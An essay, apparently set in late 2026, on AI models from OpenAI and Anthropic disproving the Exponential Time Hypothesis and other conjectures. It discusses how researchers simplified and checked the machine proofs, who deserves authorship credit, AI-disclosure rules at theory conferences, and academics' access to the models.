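In the autumn of 1985, when Lance Fortnow had just started graduate school, his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. It proved the switching lemma, which theorists use to show that certain shallow circuits cannot compute some basic functions. Fortnow spent many hours on the notation and the probabilities until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the proof, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. Fortnow recalls on the blog Computational Complexity that he had none to offer.

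Lance Fortnow knew that Håstad's switching lemma was true but could not have said why. He understood it only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof that built on one by Alexander Razborov. In late October 2026 most complexity theorists were in a similar position with ETH. Lean had checked the proof that the hypothesis was false, but few people could explain what made the new algorithm fast.

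William Thurston, a Fields medallist, made the classic case that this difference matters in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do it. In 1976 two mathematicians had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought that most people who were unhappy with that proof believed the theorem but wanted to understand why it was true.

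Thurston also described what happened after he quickly proved a series of strong theorems in the 1970s about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others to stay away because, they said, Thurston was cleaning it out. He believed that plenty of good problems remained, but he had published his answers in a form that few people could absorb. In his next subject he put far more effort into lectures, notes and ways of thinking that others could use, and they went on to prove many theorems themselves. Henry Wilton's fear about OpenAI's release of 6 October is that answers alone could harm a field, which is much like what happened to foliations.

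### The simpler proofs

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler disproofs of ETH by 28 October, when Fortnow praised them on the blog Computational Complexity for aiming at simplicity rather than the best running time. Their algorithms give up some speed, but a refutation of ETH doesn't need it. This means an author can use cruder estimates and leave out every step that only saves a logarithmic factor.

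Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation about guessing machines appeared first on X, and O'Donnell mentioned it in his paper. Trying every sequence of guesses simulates T steps of such a machine in $2^{O(T)}$ steps. Subercaseaux lowered the exponent to about $T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}$. If the logarithms are base 2 and the hidden constants are 1, the new exponent stays below the old one only once T has nearly 190 million digits.

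The observation probably took more than combining two theorems. The most compact standard translation of T steps into 3-SAT uses roughly $T \log T$ variables, which would make the new exponent larger than T, as it is for the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow doesn't say in his post whether O'Donnell, Kintali or Subercaseaux had help from AI.

Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass were more explicit about how they used AI for their 18-page proof, which appeared a month later. In a statement that Cook quotes in full, they say they used ChatGPT to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and definitions, turn sketches into formal proofs, and write and criticise the manuscript. They call it "invaluable" for part of this but credit themselves with the main ideas behind the constructions. Both are known mainly for work in cryptography, so it makes sense that they used a model to study the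 background. Cook gives no running time for their algorithm, so it isn't clear how much speed they gave up.

By then, explanations had also begun to reach people outside the field. On 21 November, Siggy (2026) outlined the argument on a general blog in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Siggy has a doctorate in physics and worked from a graduate-level text.

OpenAI had also found a faster way to multiply matrices, and ECCC (2026), an online archive of reports in complexity theory, lists two expositions of that proof. Amir Shpilka's, dated 27 October, gives a simpler, elementary proof of the same bound and provides explicit algorithms. In the other, dated a week later, Baitian Li argues that the core of OpenAI's work is one new technique. Li isolates it and names it the untwisting lemma, so readers know which step is new and can skim the rest.

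The simpler proofs that ETH is false also serve as checks. People still had to decide whether the Lean files define ETH as textbooks do. O'Donnell, Kintali, Mazor and Pass wrote for other theorists, who can see what their papers prove without first studying a machine model in a Lean file. The checks are not fully independent, since O'Donnell and Kintali were following up the companies' work, and someone who reworks an argument can repeat its mistakes. Mazor and Pass describe theirs as an alternative proof, so it is less likely to share a mistake with the companies' work.

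Anthropic had tried a different arrangement earlier in October, when its model found the faster algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. According to Aaronson (2026), the company let Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams write and announce a version that people could understand, and paid them for it, so outsiders never had to work through the model's own draft. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both arrangements. A company that pays for the explanation also chooses who writes it, while publishing a messy proof starts a race to explain it that could be "thankless, barely-credited, competitive, and unfun".

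With ETH both companies published first, and the race took two days. A less famous theorem may wait much longer for its O'Donnell.

### How the algorithm saves time

The companies' algorithms count solutions by turning the puzzle into one very large sum. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) restate the method in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*. In Anthropic's version, we first give each appearance of a variable its own copy and require copies of the same variable to agree. Then we sort the conditions into clusters. For each cluster, we list the ways of setting its copies and give each one a weight of 1 if it satisfies the cluster's conditions and 0 if it doesn't. We then pick one entry from every list and multiply their weights. The number of solutions is the sum of these products over all the picks in which the clusters agree with one another.

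The four conditions on a, b and c that introduced 3-SAT make a small example, with the first two in one cluster and the last two in another. Each cluster has eight ways to set the three variables, so there are 64 pairs of entries. The clusters agree in eight of those pairs, and in four of the eight both weights are 1. The sum is therefore 4, the right answer.

Adding the products one by one would be no faster than trying every setting, but rearranging a sum of products can often save work. Computing $wy + wz + xy + xz$ takes four multiplications, while $(w+x)(y+z)$ gives the same number with one. The sum here doesn't factor this easily because the clusters must agree, and the hard part of the proof is an algebraic method that rearranges it despite that requirement.

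*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that the method works in levels, each of which squares the number of clusters and divides the exponent, per shared bit, by a constant. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the number of clusters reaches a fixed power of n after about $\log\log n$ levels. If each level divides the exponent by $\sqrt{2}$, together they divide it by $\sqrt{\log n}$, which agrees with the running time of $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for puzzles in which the number of conditions is proportional to n. Puzzles with more conditions need preparation first, which presumably explains the extra factor of $\log\log n$ in the general bound.

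OpenAI's algorithm evaluates a similar sum by interpolation, which means computing a formula's values at several points and working out the formula from those values.

People have already used ideas from these proofs for things that the theorems do not cover. Suppose someone claims that a puzzle has exactly K solutions. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which lets a sceptic test such a claim quickly by asking the claimant a series of questions. The puzzle's variables can only be true or false, but the sceptic replaces them one at a time with random numbers. A false claim almost always leads to a contradiction.

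An honest claimant has to do much more work than the sceptic. The standard way of answering the questions takes roughly $2^n$ steps. A fast method for counting solutions doesn't immediately help, because the random numbers turn each answer into a weighted sum and the companies' main theorems are about plain counts. Goenka and Jhanwar noticed that the algorithm inside the proofs works just as well when the weights are arbitrary whole numbers. A claimant can therefore find the count and every answer by running it at most $n + 3m + 1$ times, where m is the number of conditions. For puzzles with few conditions, the total time is again $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$.

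The paper on crossover points uses the same flexibility to compute, for every j, how many settings satisfy exactly j conditions. This refutes another published conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which neither company's paper mentions. The refutation also follows from the disproof of ETH by an older argument.

Szeider had calculated where OpenAI's particular algorithm stops running exhaustive search. *Lowered crossover points* considers every algorithm built on Anthropic's general plan, and estimates that none of them can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, a number with about 1,800 digits, however cleverly someone chooses the parts. Improving the constants therefore won't be enough to produce a practical algorithm, which will need a different plan.

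### Revisiting the results that assumed ETH

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, seven researchers calling themselves the MIT Hardness Group propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990, nine years before ETH (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). One of the seven, Erik Demaine, co-wrote the textbook on hardness that Fortnow had called badly timed. The group's conclusion is nearly the opposite of that of *WIRED*, which claimed in a 29 October headline that AI had made decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

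For 3-SAT, SH states that no algorithm runs in time $2^{n^c}$ for any c below 1. The new algorithm is consistent with both SH and Gasarch's replacement for ETH. SH is the stronger conjecture, since Gasarch makes the same claim for only some c. Several people had suggested SH's 3-SAT form as a "Weak ETH" in the days after the disproof. Stearns and Hunt had stated their original version for conditions of any length and measured the size of the whole puzzle. Brunner and colleagues proved that the two versions are equivalent.

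They then show how to convert an old lower bound into a new one. What matters is how much a 3-SAT puzzle grows when someone translates it into the other problem. Take the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a planar network, one that can be drawn without crossing lines. A puzzle with s variables and conditions becomes a network of about $s^2$ points. An algorithm that solved the network problem in time $2^{N^{0.49}}$ for N points would solve 3-SAT in time about $2^{s^{0.98}}$, and SH rules that out. Brunner and colleagues convert about 20 bounds in this way. Four of them, leaving out factors that are polynomial in the size of the input, are:

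| Problem | Size after translation from 3-SAT | Running time ruled out by ETH | Running time ruled out by SH, for every ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network with three colours | s | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Round trip in a planar network | $s^2$ | $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Placing guards to watch over a terrain | $s^3$ | $2^{o(n^{1/3})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/3-\varepsilon})}$ |
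| Clique with one point from each row of a k × k grid | $s/\log s$ | $2^{o(k \log k)}$ | $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |

In the first three rows the loss is tiny, and most authors could probably correct their papers by changing a few exponents. The loss in the last row matters to specialists. Trying every way to pick one point from each row of a $k \times k$ grid takes $k^k$ steps, or $2^{k \log k}$, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better. SH does not rule out removing the $\log k$ factor from the exponent, so an algorithm running in time $2^{O(k)}$ might exist.

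Szeider suggested on 30 October that researchers simply assume the old bound for this problem. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't seem to threaten it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) reports that direct translations of the grid problem into SAT produce either conditions that are too long or too many variables, and that a speed-up is known only for grids in which few pairs of rows contain points that are not joined. That paper explores a different replacement for ETH, starting from the assumption that no algorithm can find a clique of size k in a network of n points in time bounded by a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on k.

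People had begun this work by 27 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Brunner and colleagues cite Michael Lampis, who that day answered a question on a theory forum about how to salvage arguments that assume ETH. On the same day, Pasin Manurangsi revised a 2016 paper about finding dense groups in networks and changed "ETH-hardness" in its title to "Almost-ETH-hardness". A group at the University of California, San Diego, extended one of Manurangsi's arguments on 28 October, and Xiaoyu Li examined the consequences for learning theory a day later.

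Other researchers have been working out which problems the new algorithm speeds up. In *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), one group lists several that now have subexponential algorithms, including vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every line of a network. The problems the group studies mostly require the chosen points to form one connected piece, and it knows of no way to write that requirement in 3-SAT without using about $n \log n$ variables, which is too many. The paper partly answers the blog reader who wanted a name for the class of problems that the algorithm helps with.

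Results about approximation are harder to repair. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) studies how to find a nearly shortest network connecting given points when extra junctions are allowed. Its lower bounds come close to the running time of the best known algorithm under the weaker hypothesis, SH, but would have matched it under Gap-ETH, a stronger version of ETH about approximate answers. The paper notes that many questions researchers had considered settled are open again, and that theorists still disagree about whether SH is reasonable. They have good reason to disagree, since the evidence for SH is no better than it was for ETH. Brunner and colleagues have prepared a "line of succession" of even weaker hypotheses in case SH is disproved too.

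They used OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol to help draft, search the literature, and develop and check details of the proofs. They say the main ideas came from a discussion among themselves, and they take responsibility for the content. A model could probably do much of the remaining conversion, which is mostly finding a translation in an old paper and working out how much it enlarges the puzzle. Deciding which hypothesis to believe is harder to delegate, because theorists have to be willing to build on the hypothesis chosen.

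### Is explanation a lasting human task?

Fortnow's experience is some evidence against the common hope that interpretation will remain a human job even if machines prove all the theorems. He finds Claude better at writing up theorems than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at proving them. He also points out that a reader stuck on a step can now ask a model. He used to ask a paper's authors only as a last resort, unless he could talk to them in person.

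Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked towards the unique games conjecture since about 2009, and OpenAI's model proved it in the release of 6 October. That night she sent messages about the proof to her husband, Aaronson, who published them. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one central construction was for, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

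She spent essentially all her time on the proof for the next few weeks, working with Astra and with colleagues including Håstad and Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By the end of October she had given two talks on it and was offering other theorists her "mental map" of the argument. She puts a new way of encoding information at its centre, which she had called "alien craziness" on the first night and now calls "Hadamard with a noise test".

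This is the best evidence here that people still add something, since an expert with full access to a good model needed weeks and the company of other experts to reach an explanation she was happy with. If each of the 372 problems took one such person three weeks, the whole release would take more than 21 years of specialists' time. Most of the results will get less expert time than that, and for those a version by Claude may be the only readable one for years.

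The usual reply, which is correct, is that understanding has to happen in people, so they cannot hand it over to a machine. Aaronson takes a similar view when he says that digesting the new proofs would help keep human understanding at the centre of the field, unless one is happy to outsource that as well. But this is a stronger argument for human readers than for human explainers. People who want to play the piano have to practise themselves, and that doesn't settle whether their teacher must be human. If a model's explanation gives a student a better grasp of the 3-SAT algorithm than O'Donnell's does, then Thurston's goal has been met without O'Donnell.

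People might also learn less from a model that removes every difficulty. Nisan once told Fortnow that a badly written proof leads to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details. Fortnow learned to explain two other famous theorems by struggling with early versions of them, but after the same kind of struggle with Håstad's manuscript, he had nothing to tell Sipser.

To find out, theorists could give some graduate students O'Donnell's paper, others a version written by a model, and a third group the model's version along with permission to ask the model questions. After a week, a professor who doesn't know who read what could ask each student to explain, without notes, why the algorithm is fast.

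## Who should get the credit?

Hiring committees use the author list on a mathematics paper to decide whose work to reward, readers use it to find out who will answer for a mistake, and anyone interested in a result's history uses it to see who found it. One list can serve all three purposes because the same people have normally had the idea, understood it and written it up.

A model at each company found the algorithm that disproved ETH, but no university can promote a model, and nobody can invite one to a seminar to defend a lemma. The specialists who may one day defend the lemmas did not find them, so any author line for such a paper will mislead somebody.

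### What the companies put in the author line

*ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026) reports that the only listed author of OpenAI's manuscript is "OPENAI". Yet OpenAI also wrote, in a passage that Pearl quotes, that it does not "seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by our internal models." The byline is compatible with that statement if the company's name only shows where the manuscript came from.

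OpenAI loses very little by including the disclaimer. Citations and prizes can make an assistant professor's career, but a company gains mainly when customers and investors read that its model disproved a famous hypothesis. OpenAI opened the same announcement by presenting "three new discoveries", so it got that benefit anyway.

The disclaimer does not pass the credit to anyone else either. Pearl understands the shepherd plan as a way to spread the discoveries, and the credit for them, among academics, who are often the people whose work the models built on. But shepherds can fairly claim credit only for what they add, so Impagliazzo and Paturi cannot claim credit for disproving ETH, however carefully they examine the disproof.

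Anthropic lists itself as the author of *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* on Hexagon and names an internal Claude model as the discoverer in the abstract. Hexagon's labels also mark the text as mainly AI-generated and only partly understood by people, which an author line can't show. The label on understanding would be more useful if it listed which parts people understand and who understands them. As it is, a reader stuck on a lemma has nobody to write to, because the provenance statement refers only to "Anthropic researchers".

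### The signed paper on 3SUM and shortest paths

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) describe how that discovery reached them in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An Anthropic employee, whom they do not name, had asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. These are secure only if it is hard to find a k-point clique whose connecting lines have weights that add up to zero. The model instead found a faster way to do this, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input.

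In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. They kept the central algorithm but presented it differently and changed its numerical parameters. They replaced one of the model's translations between problems with translations that theorists had already published. They also developed a version that answers each question as it arrives, and used it to refute three more conjectures.

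Their paper appeared on 5 October and lists two authors. The abstract states that Claude discovered the algorithm and that the authors "take full responsibility for this paper". After they finished writing, Anthropic had a model check the main theorems in Lean. The check covers the headline results for integers, but not the versions for arbitrary real numbers or the one-at-a-time version that the authors added. Readers depend on the two authors for the correctness of those unchecked results.

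This is the clearest separation of roles in any of these papers, but other researchers blurred it within weeks. On 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026) gave a simpler argument with weaker exponents in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. Their introduction attributes the main innovation to Alman and Vassilevska Williams and does not mention Claude, which made the discovery. In Fortnow and Gasarch's post of 1 November, Gasarch wrote that Anthropic had obtained the algorithms and called the paper a "writeup", without mentioning its new theorems.

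| Paper | Author line | Stated role of AI | People who take responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's on ETH | OpenAI | An internal model produced the result | None by name |
| Anthropic's on ETH | Anthropic | An internal model found the core algorithm and helped with the presentation | None by name |
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Both people | An internal model found the algorithm; public Claude helped with writing, figures and checking | Both |
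| Karingula and Lovett | Both people | A swarm of agents looked for simplifications; ChatGPT and Codex helped refine the proof | Both |

Mathematicians usually refer to a theorem by the surnames on the paper, so even a careful statement in the abstract can't fully control who gets the credit. Someone who cites the 3SUM algorithm could avoid this by using the longer but more accurate wording "found by Claude, proved in this form by Alman and Vassilevska Williams".

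### Who answers for a mistake?

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). Its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), sets the rules on authorship. ACM (2023) requires every author to be an identifiable human being, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution and to take full responsibility for the content. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that nobody may list an AI tool as an author "under any conditions". ACM (2023) also forbids collective authorship. SIGCHI's *ACM Publications Policy*, a guide for conferences on human–computer interaction, explains that members of a community may be listed as individual authors but the community as a whole may not.

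Neither company could therefore submit its ETH paper to STOC with its current author line. Each could add employees as authors, but they would have to answer for the whole paper, and Anthropic's label suggests that nobody there was ready to. STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2026 also expects one author of each accepted paper to give a talk at the conference, which would be difficult for a proof that nobody understands.

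A strict standard for authorship is right here, because a reader with a question about a particular page needs a person who has understood it. A company can correct its record, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three papers a day after the October release, but it can't replace that person. Alman and Vassilevska Williams can fill that role for their work, while the two companies' papers on ETH offer no such person.

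The ACM's conditions don't provide for someone who can vouch for an argument but didn't help to create it. A specialist who spent three months on OpenAI's manuscript, confirmed every step and changed nothing could take full responsibility for the paper, but might not have made the intellectual contribution that the ACM requires, and would then get only an acknowledgement. Vouching for a long proof by a machine is harder, and more useful to readers, than much of what earns people co-authorship. Some medical journals ask for a guarantor, a named person who accepts responsibility for the whole study. Mathematicians could do the same, and name the guarantor of a machine's proof on the first page without implying that he or she discovered it.

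### What is disclosure for?

If an AI system can't be an author, its part in the work has to be recorded somewhere else. In 2023 the ACM required authors to disclose fully any content they had created with generative AI. Its current policy, reproduced in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, is less strict. Authors must describe in the methods section any use of AI that bears on their conclusions, but they no longer have to disclose AI help with writing.

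That distinction suits experimental work better than theory. The ACM's examples include data, simulations and code but not finding a proof, which is covered only by a general phrase about other parts of the research. Theory papers rarely have a methods section, and in mathematics it is hard to say where research ends and writing begins. A model that turns a one-page sketch into ten pages of proof may have supplied the argument the sketch lacked.

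Theory conferences have set different rules. STOC told authors for 2026 to follow the ACM's policy, with some key points of its own. ITCS, a smaller conference that next meets in January 2027, describes its rules as similar to STOC's and quotes the version from FOCS, the field's other leading conference. Authors must name any AI tool that generated or materially affected substantive content and indicate which parts it affected. They need not mention grammar corrections. The suggested statement ends with an assurance that the authors have verified everything, including the references.

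Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, objected that nobody had explained what to do with the information authors disclose about their AI use. As he understood it, STOC would not hold AI use against a paper even if AI had supplied both the questions and the answers. He approved of this policy because it gives authors no reason to lie, but he saw no point in asking for disclosures that the committee won't use.

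He put the question to Google's Gemini and was unimpressed by its reasons. Transparency seemed to him a circular reason for disclosure, since authors are accountable for their papers whether or not they disclose. If conferences cared about credit, he wrote, they would accept AI systems as authors. He thought referees should look for errors in every paper, and he asked how disclosure should change their checking, if that was its purpose. Clément Canonne told him he could have asked the committee that made the rule.

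A reviewer in the TYPES mailing list thread *AI-generated conference submissions* described several papers that looked like AI hallucinations. The reviewer could easily sense that something was off, because "perfect sentences seem meaningless", but finding the flaw took much more work. Referees often treat clear writing as a sign that the author understood the argument, but fluent text from a model isn't evidence of that. A referee who knows that a model wrote the text should therefore turn to the formal steps sooner and give the prose less weight.

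Readers also use disclosures to decide what to read. An anonymous commenter on Gasarch's post mostly skips papers whose authors say that they have verified the proofs and take full responsibility, arguing that people who didn't take the time to write a paper can't expect others to read it. The statement that ITCS suggests has almost the same wording about verification and responsibility. An honest author may therefore lose readers even if the committee is neutral, so Gasarch was too optimistic in thinking that nobody has a reason to lie.

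Another commenter, Eldar, guessed that conferences were collecting data to inform a later policy. He thought the right policy depends on whether one sees mathematics as a sport, as human exploration or as a tool. Fortnow replied, "Why do we have acknowledgments or even citations?"

Fortnow's reply is the most convincing. Researchers record where an idea came from, even when no committee will act on it, because others learn from it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had earlier tried approaches like the model's with other algebraic identities and failed. The footnote and their account of how Claude found the algorithm show roughly where two leading specialists had got stuck and that a model then succeeded, which readers couldn't learn from the sentence "We used Claude to assist with this paper."

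Gasarch expects everyone to be using AI for research soon, and STOC offered authors feedback from a language model before its last deadline. Once everyone uses AI, a statement that the authors used it will be uninformative, so conferences should ask for something more specific. *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, is a better model. It lists common research tasks, indicates which ones authors must disclose, and requires a section on AI use that doesn't count towards the page limit. A theory conference could ask who posed the question, who had the main idea, who filled in the details and who checked them.

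### The people whose ideas the models used

Even a good disclosure can make a discovery look more solitary than it was. The 3SUM algorithm starts from an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Suppose we want the sum $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$. Set $a_3 = 0$ and $b_3 = -b_1 - b_2$. Then, whatever numbers we choose for $r$, $s$, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$,

$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(r+a_j)(t_j+b_j)+(s-a_j)t_j\big]-(r+s)(t_1+t_2+t_3).$$

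The left side has two multiplications and the right side has seven. But we can choose r, s and the t's so that six of the seven products are useful for many different sums at once. In Karingula and Lovett's version, $6^k$ shared products serve $k \cdot 6^{k-1}$ sums, or $6/k$ shared products per sum. They take k to be at least 81, so instead of two products, each sum needs one of its own and at most about 0.07 of a shared one.

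Don Coppersmith used Schönhage's identity in 1982 to multiply long, thin matrices (tables of numbers). His method computes every entry of the answer. The model's new step was to carry out only the operations needed for the requested entries, and to show that there are few of them.

That still doesn't give an algorithm for 3SUM. The new method first speeds up solving a problem about finding triangles in networks, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9983, a saving of 0.0017. Published translations then carry half of that saving over to 3SUM and a third of it to shortest paths, which gives the exponents 1.9992 and 2.9995. Theorists, including Vassilevska Williams, had devised such translations to argue that these problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome a great success for their field, because the same connections now allow one new technique to be applied to many problems.

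Both had also co-written earlier papers on the kind of cryptographic construction that the model was asked to improve. They had helped pose the question, and Vassilevska Williams had worked on parts of the answer, before either saw the algorithm. The sentence "Claude discovered the algorithm" omits this earlier work.

None of it makes Schönhage or Coppersmith an author. Mathematicians have always built on published work, and a citation is the accepted way to acknowledge it. But whoever cites the work has to explain what they used it for. Anthropic's ETH paper has 92 references, from Stephen Cook's 1971 theorem on satisfiability to several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A list that long shows which subjects are related to the proof, but readers still have to work out which earlier ideas the proof needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams name the identity they rely on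 and explain which of its properties matter. Companies should do the same, and if their researchers don't understand a proof well enough, they have a good reason to bring in someone who does.

Some uncredited people work for the companies. The employee who set the cryptography task chose the area in which the model made its discovery, and other employees trained the model or edited the ETH paper. ACM asks authors to acknowledge lesser contributors by role, preferably with CRediT, a standard list of roles such as validation, software and writing. A company could easily acknowledge contributors this way on Hexagon.

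### Rewarding those who check and explain

People who simplify a machine's proof can already earn credit by writing papers, and O'Donnell, Kintali, Mazor and Pass all have their names on disproofs of ETH. A simpler proof with a new argument can count as the "new and original research" that STOC asks for. Theorists can also submit to the Symposium on Simplicity in Algorithms, where Timothy Chan and Qizheng He published a translation between two versions of 3SUM in 2020.

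STOC's committee may name up to three best papers, and every submission is eligible. Since the companies' own papers can't be submitted as they stand, people who rewrote the disproof of ETH could be the first to win a best paper award for it. That would be fair if the committee judged only what they had added, but an award that seemed to be for the disproof itself would be unfair and would mislead hiring committees.

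Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, offers a way round this. Uriel Feige, of the Weizmann Institute, proposes that leading conferences sort papers by how much AI contributed, and accept the best in each track:

| Class of paper | What the authors declare |
|---|---|
| No AI | They used no AI tools |
| AI acknowledged | AI did less than would earn a person co-authorship, and each author did more than the AI |
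| AI as a coauthor | All authors contributed significantly, with help from named tools |
| AI as the main contributor | They name the tools and understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions |

The proposal also answers Gasarch, because a committee would then use the disclosure. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could submit under the last heading and compete against others who had explained and extended a machine's discovery. Anthropic's ETH paper would not qualify even under that heading until someone understood it. Feige wants to preserve a community of people who can reason mathematically on their own, and a track without AI would let students show that they can.

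Its weakness is that nobody can verify a declaration that the authors used no AI. If that track became easier to enter, people would be tempted to cheat. Feige would prefer submissions that aren't anonymous, so that authors stand publicly behind what they declare. For conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers, as STOC and ITCS do, he suggests checkboxes on the submission page. I would still expect most established researchers to be honest, since a colleague or a stored chat could expose a false declaration years later.

 

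Conference tracks give no credit to people who check a proof without writing a paper. Szeider, Toledo and Busnello each examined the Lean files for ETH and published their findings under their own names. A report that a formal statement matches a textbook definition is neither new research nor a simpler proof, so it has no obvious place at STOC or at a conference on simplicity. Yet the disproof of ETH depends more on such a report than on any later exposition. Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks with the unique games proof, and this led to talks and conversations, which a committee can overlook just as easily.

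The Harvard summit's call to credit people for large collaborations would cover some of this work. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams made clear what their own involvement does not mean, and they could help their volunteers be equally precise about theirs. The meeting they have proposed could produce a volume of signed reports, each stating which file or argument the writer had checked and what remained open. A young researcher could then list that report on a CV, and a committee could read it.

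Committees would also have to give such reports real weight. A department could ask candidates for their best piece of checking or explanation as well as their best theorem, and ask outside referees whether other researchers had relied on that checking or explanation. Other researchers relied on Szeider's one-day check of OpenAI's formal statement, for example.

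## Can academics use the models that make the discoveries?

The volunteers who checked the disproof of ETH worked from what the companies chose to publish. OpenAI's manuscript and Lean files were public, as Popular AI noted the next day, but the system that produced them was internal. Anthropic's algorithm also came from a version of Claude that nobody outside the company could use. Academics could simplify the two proofs and build on them, but they could not give either model another problem.

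Academics have an obvious problem to give the models, which is the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The new algorithm does not refute it, and the MIT Hardness Group wants to base the old lower bounds on it instead. Before theorists rewrite their papers, it would help to know whether the models that refuted ETH can refute this conjecture too. If a serious attempt failed, theorists would have a kind of evidence for it that they never had for ETH. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can run that test, and neither has to report a failure.

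### OpenAI's programme for academics

OpenAI gives many academics free access to models it has released. It announced the programme on 29 July 2026, three months before the disproof, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It planned to admit 10,000 people that summer and 100,000 in all. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the free access would run through 2027. Researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure in Paris already had it.

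Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues from the same institution, who counted towards the total number of seats. By 10 August OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats. It put new applicants on a waiting list and announced a lottery for the first 10,000 seats. If every applicant had wanted all five seats, about 15% could have won.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the company raised the target to as many as 200,000 people. It offered 50,000 new grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators, so these alone could reach 150,000. But each new grant provides less than the original ones did:

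| | Launch in July | New grants in November |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the whole programme | 100,000 people | Up to 200,000 people |
| People per grant | Up to five | Up to three |
| Collaborators | From the same institution | From any eligible academic institution |
| Access | Higher usage limits and models including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| Selection | Lottery for the first 10,000 seats | First come, first served |

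ChatGPT Plus is an ordinary subscription that costs $20 a month. A full grant of three seats for a year is therefore worth $720, and all 50,000 grants would cost $36 million at the list price. The total is large, but a well-funded professor who wasn't using AI was probably not held back by $20 a month. The grants will help most where research budgets are small, provided that OpenAI offers ChatGPT there.

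According to OpenAI's help page for the programme, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, only research faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years can apply. Doctoral students, who are among the people with most at stake, need an invitation, and a supervisor with six students can invite only two of them. Letting people invite collaborators from other universities is an improvement, though, because many mathematicians work mainly with colleagues elsewhere.

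OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, and has a programme that gives researchers credits for running models through their own software, according to R&D World.

### What the free seats include

Plus subscribers can use OpenAI's best released models, but only in some products and up to a usage limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error*, reports that they have had GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol since 17 November in Work, a tool for longer tasks, and Codex, a tool for programming. They got Sol in ordinary chat six days later. In September, OpenAI told subscribers that Plus did not include GPT-6 Pro, the premium chat version of the previous Astra model. Academics who won seats in the summer had been promised a Pro model, and their awards keep those terms.

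In August, OpenAI restored five-hour usage limits on its Plus plan to manage its computing resources (Gangwar, *Bad news*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that in September the limits allowed about 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra every five hours, compared with 250 to 2,000 to a lighter model (최, *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'*, 2026). Longer tasks use up the allowance sooner.

Three days after applications for the new grants opened, Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that OpenAI had corrected a billing mistake and that paying users would reach their limits up to 40% faster. If the same task uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, a subscriber can do about 71% as much work as before. These figures are only a guide for academics, whose awards may carry different limits.

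Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens to find its algorithm for 3-SAT. If a long message to Astra produces 50,000 tokens, which is a guess, matching that would take 280 messages. This is about a day and a half of continuous use at 45 messages every five hours, or 12 days at five messages every five hours. Weekly limits could make it take much longer, but a patient academic could probably get that much text out of a free seat. The bigger obstacle is that the text would come from a different model than the one that found the algorithm.

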